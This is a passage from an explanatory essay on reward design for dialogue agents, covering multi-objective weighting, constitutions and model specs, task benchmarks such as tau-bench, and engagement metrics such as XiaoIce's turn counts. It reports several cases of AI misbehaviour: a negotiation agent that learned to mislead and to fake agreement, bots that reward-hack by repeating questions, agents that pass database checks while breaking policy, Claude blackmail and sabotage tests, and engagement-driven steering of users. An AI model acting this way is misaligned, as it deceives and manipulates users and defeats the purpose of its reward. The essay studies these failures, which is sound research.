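| One of the three models at random each turn | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| One of the three models, chosen by the classifier | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| All three collections, corrected mix | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Corrected mix, then the blended conversations | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

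The margins of error are 0.2 to 0.3, so the last three systems are about equally good, and all of them are better than any single-skill model. A supervised target can evidently hold at least three qualities. The comparison between the random and classifier-based systems is the most informative, because they use the same three models and differ only in whether the skill suits that point in the conversation. Their overall scores differ by 0.8.

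Smith and colleagues chose skills that are easy to tell apart and already had their own datasets. They think the method would extend to other skills that meet the same conditions, such as humour. Honesty and tact are harder to separate this way because a reply often needs both in the same sentence. Separate datasets of honest and tactful replies don't show how to tell someone an unwelcome truth tactfully.

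### What a weighted sum cannot choose

When developers mix collections, they also decide how much each one counts. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples comes from collection 1 and the rest from collection 2, training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_1 + (1-\alpha) L_2$$

which is a weighted sum of the two losses. Developers who score replies for several qualities usually add up the scores in the same way. *SURF* (2026), a paper on choosing such weights, notes that weighted sums remain attractive in practice for balancing helpfulness, faithfulness, harmlessness and style.

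Weighted sums have a limitation that no choice of weights removes. Imagine three agents, which judges have scored from 0 to 1 for warmth and for useful advice. Agent A scores (0.9, 0.1), agent B (0.45, 0.45) and agent C (0.1, 0.9). With a weight of $w$ on warmth and $1-w$ on advice, their totals are

$$A: 0.1 + 0.8w \qquad B: 0.45 \qquad C: 0.9 - 0.8w$$

The totals for A and C always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. B's total is 0.45 whatever the weights are, so it never wins. With equal weights, A and C tie at 0.5, though they are about as different as two agents can be. *ParetoHqD* (2025) raises both problems in its criticism of weighted sums for training language models.

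Neither A nor C beats B on both qualities, so B isn't simply a bad agent. All three lie on the Pareto front, the set of options for which any alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. This front is concave, meaning that B falls short of the straight line between A and C. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that a weighted sum can find only the end points of such a front. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on tuning prompts, credits the general result to Das and Dennis in 1997. If B scored 0.55 on both qualities, it would win only with a weight on warmth between about 0.44 and 0.56.

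A good reply to this objection is that a developer could use A for half of all conversations and C for the other half, which would average 0.5 on both qualities and beat B on each. If only averages matter, the weighted sum gives the right result by rejecting B. But every conversation would be lopsided. One user who has just lost out on a job would get sympathy but no ideas, and the next would get interview tips but no sympathy. A developer who wants to avoid this has to score each conversation by its weaker quality or require at least 0.4 on both, and either rule picks B.

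Supervised learning tends to produce a model that alternates between warm and practical replies, because it imitates the mix in the recorded conversations. The model gives replies that are both warm and practical only as often as people wrote them. Smith and colleagues' random system alternated in a similar way within a single conversation. People liked it less than two of the three models it was made from, though the differences were close to the size of the error.

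Google's LaMDA combined a weighted sum with a minimum requirement. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers label replies separately for safety and for whether they were sensible, specific and interesting. They added interestingness because a reply could be sensible and specific but still poor. For example, answering "How do I throw a ball?" by saying that you pick it up first and then throw it is sensible and specific but unhelpful.

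LaMDA learned to predict these labels as well as to write replies. For each message it produced several candidates, discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The ranking score adds a candidate's probabilities of being sensible, specific and interesting, with the first counted three times. A candidate with probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.15. One with 0.85, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 3.85 and ranks higher, although it is slightly less likely to make sense. Unsafe candidates never reach the ranking, so being interesting cannot make up for being unsafe. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the triple weight because it worked well in practice.

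They also used the predictions to filter 2.5 million turns of recorded dialogue. They kept about 800,000 turns that were safe, sensible, specific and interesting enough, then trained LaMDA on those with the ordinary supervised loss. All the scores improved. Crowdworkers found LaMDA's replies more interesting than those of other crowdworkers, although Thoppilan and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers weren't paid to be interesting. LaMDA still scored well below people on safety.

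So filtering can raise several qualities together, provided somebody has defined each one. Thoppilan and colleagues saw the main weaknesses in their definitions. They had merged many safety objectives into a single yes-or-no score, which made it hard to give some more weight than others. The objectives reflected an American setting, and what seems polite or offensive differs between societies. Labeling single replies also misses harms that develop slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on the bot.

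### Writing the target down first

More recently, developers have started from a written document, often called a constitution or specification, that describes how the model should behave. A language model then composes training replies to match it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) gives a simple example: a model criticises an answer in the light of one written principle and rewrites it, and supervised training then uses the rewritten answers. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model answers with the whole constitution in view, and the researchers keep only answers and reasoning that are consistent with it. They then train on these answers without showing the constitution, so that the trained model behaves as if it were there. (They also use a constitution to score replies in reinforcement learning.)

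Other projects use variations of this method. *Open Character Training* (2025) puts a list of character traits into a teacher model's instructions and uses the teacher's replies as the preferred reply in each training pair. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a constitution of 35 articles, on subjects from honesty to wellbeing, and tags each training reply with the articles it follows. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses the company's constitution to write replies in line with its values and to rank possible replies.

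This largely removes the problem of rarity, because a capable model can write replies that are kind, specific, honest, open-ended and brief on request, so nobody has to search the records for the 3% that are. The developer still has to decide what should happen when these qualities conflict and how much of each a situation calls for. The developer now has to put those decisions in the document, or the model that writes the replies will make them.

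Writing down the desired qualities helps, since examples alone leave a lot open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same chats about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second to endorse more pro-American political opinions. Since the chats were identical, they alone could not have determined which value each copy learned.

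The reasons given in the training replies also matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%.

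A smaller set of examples, in which the user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, did slightly better still. Claude wrote a reply to each request, then reread it next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. The rate of misconduct after this training was about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewrite. These tests measure serious misconduct, so they don't show whether the same procedure makes an agent a better conversation partner.

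How much explanation the document should contain is still an open question. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for each rule and one that added detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. One model twisted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the bare list, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

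Conflicts between principles are harder to deal with. The Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour, uses a ranking to resolve them. According to *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), every section has one of five levels of authority, and the higher level takes precedence. The ranking doesn't settle conflicts between principles on the same level, which could easily include warmth and candour.

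Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such clashes systematically. They generated over 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflicted. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph saying that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve leading models answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

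Some of that is expected from companies with different aims. The results for five OpenAI models are more telling, because all five were supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges check the answers against its full text. All five models failed the check on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most with each other. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or could be read in more than one way. They had designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday chat, and OpenAI has since revised the document.

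In other cases, the five models gave very different answers and all the answers passed, so the document did not indicate which was best. A developer who used it to filter training replies would keep them all, and supervised learning would reproduce the mixture. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same wording, so the replies that pass such a filter depend partly on which model is the judge.

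## What reward does a task supply, and what is missing when there is no task?

In task-oriented dialogue, developers can base a reward on facts such as whether the agent found the right train. Two judges will probably agree on that, even if they interpret a written standard of conversation differently. Developers still have to decide how much to penalize the agent for a long or clumsy conversation, and the agent may earn the reward in ways they didn't intend.

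### Success minus costs

In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino compared two spoken agents that gave Italian train times. Agent A checked what it had heard with a direct question, such as whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milan. Agent B mentioned the cities in its next question and relied on the caller to object. Agent A succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the comparison could not show whether success or length mattered more.

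In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula for such cases:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures task success. In a train enquiry, the agent and the caller must exchange four facts: the two cities, the part of the day and the time of a suitable train. If they get 79.5% of the facts right, and chance alone would give 7.9%, then $\kappa = (0.795 - 0.079)/(1 - 0.079) \approx 0.78$. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number that repair misunderstandings. The function $\mathcal{N}$ expresses each quantity in standard deviations above or below its average, which puts them all on one scale.

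The weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ come from users. People try the agents and rate their satisfaction, and a regression finds the weights that best predict the ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for sixteen users and got

$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs})$$

In this example Agent A again succeeds more often, but Agent B scores higher (0.44 versus −0.44) because its callers spend far less of the conversation on repairs. Once developers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without collecting more ratings, so the formula could serve as a reward.

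Even when the task is looking up train times, it supplies only part of the reward. The task defines success, but users' ratings determine how to weigh success against the trouble of achieving it. Walker and colleagues warned that weights fitted to one agent or task might not suit another. They also noted that their success measure gives no extra credit for suggesting an express over a slow local train. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use their framework much less because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

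### The price of a turn

Developers can also skip the survey and choose the numbers themselves. Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, did this for an agent that helps people find a film in a database. The agent asks about details such as the actor or the genre, then ends the conversation by presenting five films in order. If the right film is in position $r$, the agent receives

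$$2\left(1 - \frac{r-1}{5}\right)$$

which is 2 for first place and 0.4 for fifth. It receives −1 if the film isn't on the list or the conversation runs past ten turns. Every turn also costs 0.1. An agent that puts the right film first after four turns therefore earns 1.6, and one that puts it third earns 0.8.

These numbers determine when the agent should stop asking questions. If a successful search earns 1.2 on average before turn penalties, success is worth 2.2 more than failure, so another question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 4.5 percentage points. Doubling the turn penalty to 0.2 raises that threshold to about 9 points. Dhingra and colleagues note that developers can trade success against dialogue length by changing the reward this way.

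Training on this reward worked fairly well. In simulated conversations about 428 films, a hand-written policy found the right film 76% of the time and took 3.94 turns on average. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the same language-understanding component, succeeded 80% of the time and took 3.37 turns on average. With real people, it succeeded 74% of the time.

However, the right penalty for each turn depends on the task. According to *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017), if success counts for too much relative to this penalty, the agent has little reason to avoid behaviour that irritates users, such as asking them to repeat themselves. If success counts for too little, the agent proposes something before it has found out what the user needs.

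Earlier systems often used a reward of 20 for success and −1 for each turn. Ultes and colleagues looked for a better balance between success and length in six domains. They trained one policy per domain under randomly varied weights, then tested it at nine fixed settings. They chose a setting for each domain by hand, looking for a point beyond which more weight on success no longer raised the success rate, and then trained new policies with the chosen rewards.

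| Domain | Search criteria | Chosen reward for success | Success rate with reward of 20 | Success rate with chosen reward | Average turns, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 3 | 14 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4, 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 5 | 30 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1, 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 6 | 47 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5, 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 6 | 30 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0, 8.0 |
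| Televisions | 6 | 30 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4, 7.4 |
| Laptops | 11 | 47 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5, 8.7 |

If the reward for success is 20, an extra turn is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points; if the reward is 47, about 2 points are enough. The higher reward suits laptops, where a buyer may have eleven criteria and an agent that stops early will often miss one. For Cambridge restaurants, the search led to a poor choice that lowered the success rate and saved almost no time.

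All these conversations were simulated, so the exact rewards may not suit real customers. Somebody also had to decide that gaining 3.3 points of success was worth 0.6 extra turns for the San Francisco restaurant agent, and no search can remove the need for that judgement. Weighted sums also cannot select some balanced policies, whatever the weights.

### When the score is right and the behaviour is wrong

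In a negotiation game, the rules fix the score exactly. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of people divided a few books, hats and balls between them by typing messages. Each person had a private list of what the items were worth to them, and all the items together were worth 10 points. A pair that failed to agree got nothing.

The pairs produced 5,808 negotiations. A network trained to imitate most of them wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues improved it in two ways. First, they used reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitator and learned from the points it scored. Second, they used look-ahead, in which the program wrote ten candidates before each message, simulated five endings for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. The table gives average points, with failed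 negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Against the imitator: agent, opponent | Against people: agent, person | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 7.3, 5.1 | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with look-ahead | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

The last agent did far better than the first when negotiating with the imitator. With people, it earned 8.0 points per completed deal, but so many people walked away that its overall average was no higher than the imitator's. Its human partners also earned less than the imitator's did. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked better on the imitator than on people, who often chose to get no points rather than give in.

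The agent also learned to mislead, though nobody had designed it to. In one negotiation, only the two hats were worth anything to it. It first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, as if giving up the books were a concession, and got all 10 of its possible points. The agent was scored on the items it got, regardless of honesty. Lewis and colleagues explain that people in the records were generally honest, so an imitator would give a deceptive message a low probability, although the message might earn a high score.

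The agent sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the records, messages that began this way usually came near the end of the negotiation, and the other person rarely kept negotiating. Lewis and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to use these phrases to get its own offer accepted.

Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because, when both agents learned, their messages moved away from human language, a problem called language drift. The points depend only on who gets which items, so two agents lose nothing by using words in a way that only they understand. To limit drift, the researchers also trained the agent on human negotiations again after every four reinforcement updates. The KL penalty in current training serves a similar purpose.

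Some hard bargaining is to be expected in a negotiation, because the two sides' interests conflict. But in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019) had trouble with a cooperative task. One agent looked for a restaurant and the other provided information. In the main experiment, both earned a reward when the restaurant met all the seeker's requirements and the provider had answered all the seeker's questions. Each agent also received its own small penalties, such as for leaving a question unanswered. These agents succeeded in 66.3% of conversations, compared with 46.3% for agents trained by imitation.

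Papangelis and colleagues then tried rewarding each agent for success from its own point of view. Suppose the seeker wants cheap Italian food but asks only for Italian food, and the provider offers an expensive Italian restaurant. The conversation counts as a success for the provider because it met every requirement it heard. Under these rewards the agents did worse overall and stopped helping each other. The provider asked few questions, and the seeker didn't repeat its requirements after a wrong offer. Papangelis and colleagues give no figures for this experiment, but the provider's behaviour makes sense, since a question could only reveal more requirements to meet.

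### Checking the database

Current customer-service agents can do much more than these early systems, and developers often test them by checking a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains test tasks for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent talks to the customer, reads the company's policy and uses software tools to look up or change records.

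In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the policy allows only one of these, she prefers the one that saves her more, but she wants to know both amounts. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. If either check fails, the reward is 0. The reward does not otherwise depend on how the agent words its messages or orders its questions.

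*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends this kind of check because it gives clear criteria for success and leaves no room for subjective judgement. But writing the tasks still takes much judgement. If the instructions don't mention a preferred payment method, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time, so several final databases could be correct. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task, looked for ambiguities and rewrote the instructions until only one outcome was possible. They ran each shop task more than 40 times.

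Even so, errors remained. *MAD-OPD* (2026) uses a release of the successor, τ²-bench, with more than 75 fixes to the shop and airline tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that some tasks in the benchmark still have no solution or no single correct outcome.

An agent can also behave badly and still get a perfect score. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm. This breaks the company's policy, but the database ends up the same as if the agent had asked. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that checking only the final state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. An agent could therefore get full marks for processing the right return even if it had been rude to the customer for twenty turns.

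More recent versions have brought back some judgement. Since March 2026, τ²-bench has scored most shop tasks partly on written statements that a language model judges, though *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) found such statements in only 40 of the 114 tasks. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems build customer-service agents, six of the 53 tasks include a judged rule about phrasing.

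### What open conversation lacks

In the water bottle example, a programmer can write down exactly what the database should contain at the end. When someone writes "I didn't get the job," the developer has no such success state to compare with the outcome. Making the user feel better may be the wrong goal, because she might be better served by learning that she had answered the main interview question badly, even if she felt worse for a day.

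A conversation without a task also has no agreed end. The film agent finishes by presenting its list, and the simulated customer in τ-bench sends a signal when it is done, so the program can calculate the score at that point. The user who didn't get the job may stop after two messages and return a week later. If the developer scores each session as it closes, the reward will favour comforting replies. If he waits a month, it may favour advice that led to another application. He also can't tell whether to add or subtract 0.1 for each turn.

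Her purpose may also be unclear, even to her. She might want sympathy, practical help or a distraction. The simulated customers in τ-bench have a fixed purpose because somebody wrote it for them, but Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues (2020) observe in *I love your chain mail!* that goals in real life are implicit. The agent can ask what she wants, and often should. But if she answers that she just wanted to tell someone, a program still has nothing to check.

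Some replies do contain checkable claims. If she asks how soon she can apply to the same company again, the company's website may give the rule. But if the agent suggests that the company probably had an internal candidate in mind, neither is likely to find out whether this is true. The lack of a source of truth, which OpenAI described when it launched ChatGPT, is worse here than for factual questions. Even a true claim may be the wrong thing to bring up at that moment.

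Finally, a score for the whole conversation would not show which replies had earned it, a problem called credit assignment. Tasks have this problem too. The training method behind the film agent adjusts every action in a conversation according to the same total, so a pointless question in a successful search gets as much credit as a good one. These errors average out only over many conversations. One version of the agent, which also had to learn to understand users' messages, almost always failed when it started from random settings. Dhingra and colleagues explain that it had no way to determine whether a failure came from asking the wrong questions or presenting the wrong films. They solved this by first training it to imitate a hand-written agent.

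The negotiating agent's training used a discount to divide credit among its words. The last word got the full score, and each earlier word got 5% less than the one after it. In a fifty-word negotiation, roughly the average length in the records, the first word therefore got about 8% as much credit as the last. Giving later words more credit is a reasonable guess for bargaining, but in a conversation about a lost job, the first reply might well matter most.

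Task developers can compensate for these crude rules by repeating the same task many times and comparing what the agent did in each attempt. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran GPT-5-mini 50 times on each of 200 tasks from τ²-bench, and on 123 of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Developers can't make the same comparison with a real user, because they can't return her to the moment she opened the rejection email and try another reply.

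Comparing different users instead takes a lot of data. Suppose asking "What happened?" raises the chance that a user is better off a month later from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 1,560 conversations with the question and as many without it. Those conversations would test only one question in one situation, and the developer would also need a way to find out a month later which users were better off.

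### Giving chat an artificial goal

Prabhumoye and colleagues tried to get around these problems by giving chat a goal that a program could check. They used a text-based game set in a medieval fantasy world, with 1,755 characters and 3,462 objects. The agent plays one character and, using only speech, has to get another to take a particular action, such as picking up a weapon or hugging the agent. It receives a reward of 1 if the other character takes that action within a set number of turns, and 0 otherwise.

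This provides the success state and end point that ordinary chat lacks. Credit assignment is also easier because an episode lasts at most three turns. Prabhumoye and colleagues used actions from recorded games between people as goals, and gave the agent the same setting. The other character was a fixed model trained to imitate human players. To prevent language drift, they used reinforcement learning only to choose the topic of each message or to select a message from a short list of human-written ones.

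In three-turn episodes, the other character performed the chosen game action 35% of the time after randomly picked messages, since it often did so anyway. The rate was 41% with a model that imitated what people had said before such actions, and 56% with the topic-choosing agent. For gestures and expressions, such as smiling, the rates were 20%, 26% and 48%. The agent's messages usually fitted the scene. For example, a guard who wanted an archer to take a weapon told him that the king kept his best weapons there and invited him to look.

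The agent learned much less about planning ahead. It succeeded 69% of the time when one of its available messages could achieve the goal in a single turn, and 7% of the time otherwise. It also repeated itself in about a quarter of the episodes.

A bigger difficulty is that the goal was the agent's, not the other character's. In one successful episode, an agent playing a songbird had the goal of making a wasp hit it. It told the wasp to get out, and the wasp attacked. The agent earned the same reward as another agent that got a hug by making a friendly remark to some turtles.

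A developer could set similar goals for a conversation with a user who has lost her job. A program can check whether she writes "thank you" or opens a page of job advertisements, and reinforcement learning would probably make both more common. An agent trained this way would learn to steer her towards the action the developer rewarded, whether or not it was what she needed.

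## Can developers write a reward for open conversation by hand?

A developer can reward features of the conversation itself rather than something the user does. A program can compute features such as variety and length without asking anyone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues tried this with a chatbot trained on film subtitles.

### Three formulas for a good reply

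Their reward for a reply $a$ has three parts. The first, ease of answering, is

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a)$$

Here $S$ is a list of $N_S = 8$ dull replies, such as "I have no idea", $N_s$ is the number of tokens in dull reply $s$, and $p$ is the probability an ordinary imitator assigns to $s$. A reply scores well if the imitator is unlikely to answer it with one of these dull replies.

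The second part, information flow, is meant to stop an agent from repeating itself:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$$

The network represents each turn as a vector, or list of numbers, and $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ are the vectors for two consecutive turns by the same agent. When the vectors point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the reward is 0. The reward rises as the cosine falls toward 0.

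The third part, coherence, uses mutual information to keep the reply relevant:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid q, p') + \frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)$$

The other speaker's last message is $q$, the turn before it is $p'$, and $N_a$ and $N_q$ are the lengths of the reply and the message. The first term is higher when the reply is likely in this context, and the second is higher when a reversed model can predict the message from the reply. The total reward is $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$.

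Suppose the agent asks how an interview went and the user answers, "I didn't get the job." Three possible replies might score as follows, using invented but plausible values.

| Reply | Ease of answering | Information flow | Coherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry" | 1.61 | 0.92 | −3.0 | −0.87 |
| "What happened?" | 3.00 | 0.69 | −3.4 | −0.78 |
| "Do you like jazz?" | 3.00 | 2.30 | −4.0 | −0.68 |

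The question about jazz scores highest because it is easy to answer and unrelated to the agent's previous turn. It would score below "What happened?" only if its coherence fell below about −4.2. So the same reward that favours a good question over a stock reply can also favour changing the subject, depending on fairly small differences in the numbers.

### Two copies in conversation

Li and colleagues first trained an imitator on about 80 million examples. They then used reinforcement learning to make it produce replies with high mutual information, and started the main training from that model.

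In the main training, two copies of the model talked to each other. One received an opening message from the subtitles and replied, the other answered that reply, and so on. The conversations lasted two turns at first and later up to five. The program considered five candidate replies at each turn, which allows 3,125 different five-turn conversations. Each update used the total reward of the simulated conversation, so a reply could gain credit for what came after it.

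The researchers then compared this model with the mutual-information model and the plain imitator on 1,000 opening messages.

| Model | Average turns in simulated conversation | Distinct word pairs, relative to words generated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 2.68 | 0.015 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.031 |
| Three-part reward | 4.48 | 0.041 |

The turn counts are weaker evidence than they seem. A conversation counted as over when an agent gave a reply from a list of eight dull phrases or reused more than 80% of the words in its previous turn. The reward penalises nearly the same two faults, so the longer conversations mainly show that training had its intended effect.

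Human judges gave more independent evidence. They preferred the new model's single replies 40% of the time and the mutual-information model's 36% of the time. When they read whole five-turn conversations, they preferred the new model's 72% of the time and the older model's 12%. They also found the new model's replies easier to answer, by 52% to 23%. These results fit the purpose of the training, since a reply such as "I'm 16, why are you asking?" is only slightly better than "I'm 16" but gives the other speaker something to say.

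However, both speakers in those conversations were copies of the same model. Two copies of the older model could get stuck saying "See you later" to each other, so part of the 72% probably reflects how badly its conversations broke down. Nobody tested whether people enjoyed talking to either model. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) called the results "appalling" and reasonably objected that synthetic conversations are the wrong thing to measure. Their larger argument, that mathematics rules out a machine that can converse convincingly on open-ended topics, looks much weaker now that general assistants do so every day.

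### What the formulas missed

The new model produced loops that the repetition penalty didn't cover. In one, two copies of the model are talking, and the first says its name is Daniel. The second asks how old it is. The first answers "Twelve" and asks the second's name, which is also Daniel. The first then asks the second's age. The second says it is twelve too and asks the first's name, so after six turns the conversation is back where it started.

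Each copy's consecutive turns in this loop differ, so the information-flow reward stays reasonably high. The questions are easy to answer and the answers are relevant. The rule for ending a test conversation also compared only consecutive turns, so a loop like this would have counted as a sustained conversation until it reached the turn limit, which was below eight.

Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the model considering only two turns of history. They also found that the model sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, and they describe a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. A developer can fix the Daniel loop by comparing each turn with all the earlier ones. But she has to notice a fault before she can write a penalty for it, and a stronger penalty on repetition may encourage more questions about jazz.

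They concluded that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation" and that rewards should ideally come from people.

### Rewarding whole replies

Part of the difficulty may be credit assignment, since one reward for the whole conversation has to guide the choice of every word. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, used a network with an intermediate step. Before it writes a reply, the network draws a list of 600 numbers, $z$, that acts as a rough plan for the whole reply. It then chooses the words, $a$, from a vocabulary of 20,000. Training minimises

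$$L = -\big(\alpha R \ln p(z \mid s) + \beta R \ln \pi(a \mid z, s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far and $R$ is the reward from that point on. If $R$ is high, the update makes both the plan and the words more likely. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each level changes.

The network first learned to imitate 109,000 casual conversations from Reddit and then practised with a fixed copy of itself. Saleh and colleagues limited each speaker to three turns after the opening sentence because longer conversations tended to go off topic. They wrote five rewards: for asking questions, for positive sentiment, for similarity to the other speaker's message, for avoiding words from the agent's own earlier turns, and for avoiding toxic language. For each reward, they trained one bot with updates only at the word level and another with updates at both levels. They paid 100 workers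 to chat with the bots for at least three turns, or longer if they liked, and rate them from 1 to 7.

| Reward | Quality, words only | Quality, words and plan | Chat length, words only | Chat length, words and plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2.71 | 2.51 | 12.36 | 11.56 |
| Positive sentiment | 2.80 | 2.72 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
| Low toxicity | 2.71 | 2.76 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Low repetition | 2.74 | 3.00 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
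| Questions | 2.39 | 3.27 | 12.98 | 11.68 |

The question reward produced both the best and the worst bot. A reply earned the reward if it contained a question word and a question mark, and the word-level bot quickly learned to ask one question over and over. It earned more reward than the other question bot, but people liked it much less. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that doesn't serve the reward's intended goal. The formula also sets no limit on questions, so an agent would maximize it by asking one every turn. See and colleagues had found that people enjoyed conversations most when about two turns in three contained a question.

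To make the reward harder to exploit, Saleh and colleagues combined all five terms. Low repetition received half the weight, questions a quarter, sentiment 15%, and similarity and low toxicity 5% each. The repetition penalty lowers the reward when the bot asks the same question again. Trained on this combined reward, the bot with updates at both levels scored 2.91 for quality, compared with 2.84 for the imitator it started from. Its four ratings, which also covered fluency, diversity and relevance to the user's messages, totaled 14.49 out of 28, compared with 14.27 for the imitator. The word-level bot's ratings totaled 13.84.

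That is a very small gain for five carefully chosen rewards. The rewards did change the behavior they measured, though. The imitator swore in 1.5% of its replies, and training on the toxicity penalty cut that rate by more than two thirds. In a sample conversation, a user calls the resulting bot an idiot, and it answers that it is in its sunroom a lot, which is not toxic but makes no sense.

### Counting turns

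The bot that kept asking the same question had the worst quality rating in the table but the longest chats. This is a problem for using chat length as a reward, an approach best known from Microsoft's companion chatbot XiaoIce.

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines success as the expected number of conversation turns per session. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) gives targets for different systems: one turn for a web search, one to three for a personal assistant, three to seven for a task-oriented agent, and ten or more for a social chatbot. XiaoIce's average rose from 5 turns per session in 2014 to 23 in 2016. Zhou and colleagues compare this with an average of 9 for conversations between people in their user study.

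The XiaoIce paper describes turns per session as the reward in a reinforcement learning problem, but the developers used this measure mainly to guide the design. They improved XiaoIce by trial and error and tracked the average number of turns per session. They write that they could have used reinforcement learning to train its parts together if they had been able to model what people find rewarding in conversation.

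They also anticipated that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" could inflate the count by prolonging the current session, and that a useful skill could lower it by getting the job done. So they averaged the count over millions of users and periods of one to six months, reasoning that people won't keep returning to a bot that wastes their time. This helps against bland replies, but an agent that people find hard to leave would still score well. Shum and colleagues give an example of good design in which a user asks the time and XiaoIce, which knows the answer, withholds it to start a more interesting conversation.

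XiaoIce's longest session lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. Its developers warned that people might become addicted and limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health, in effect adding a rule by hand because more turns were no longer better.

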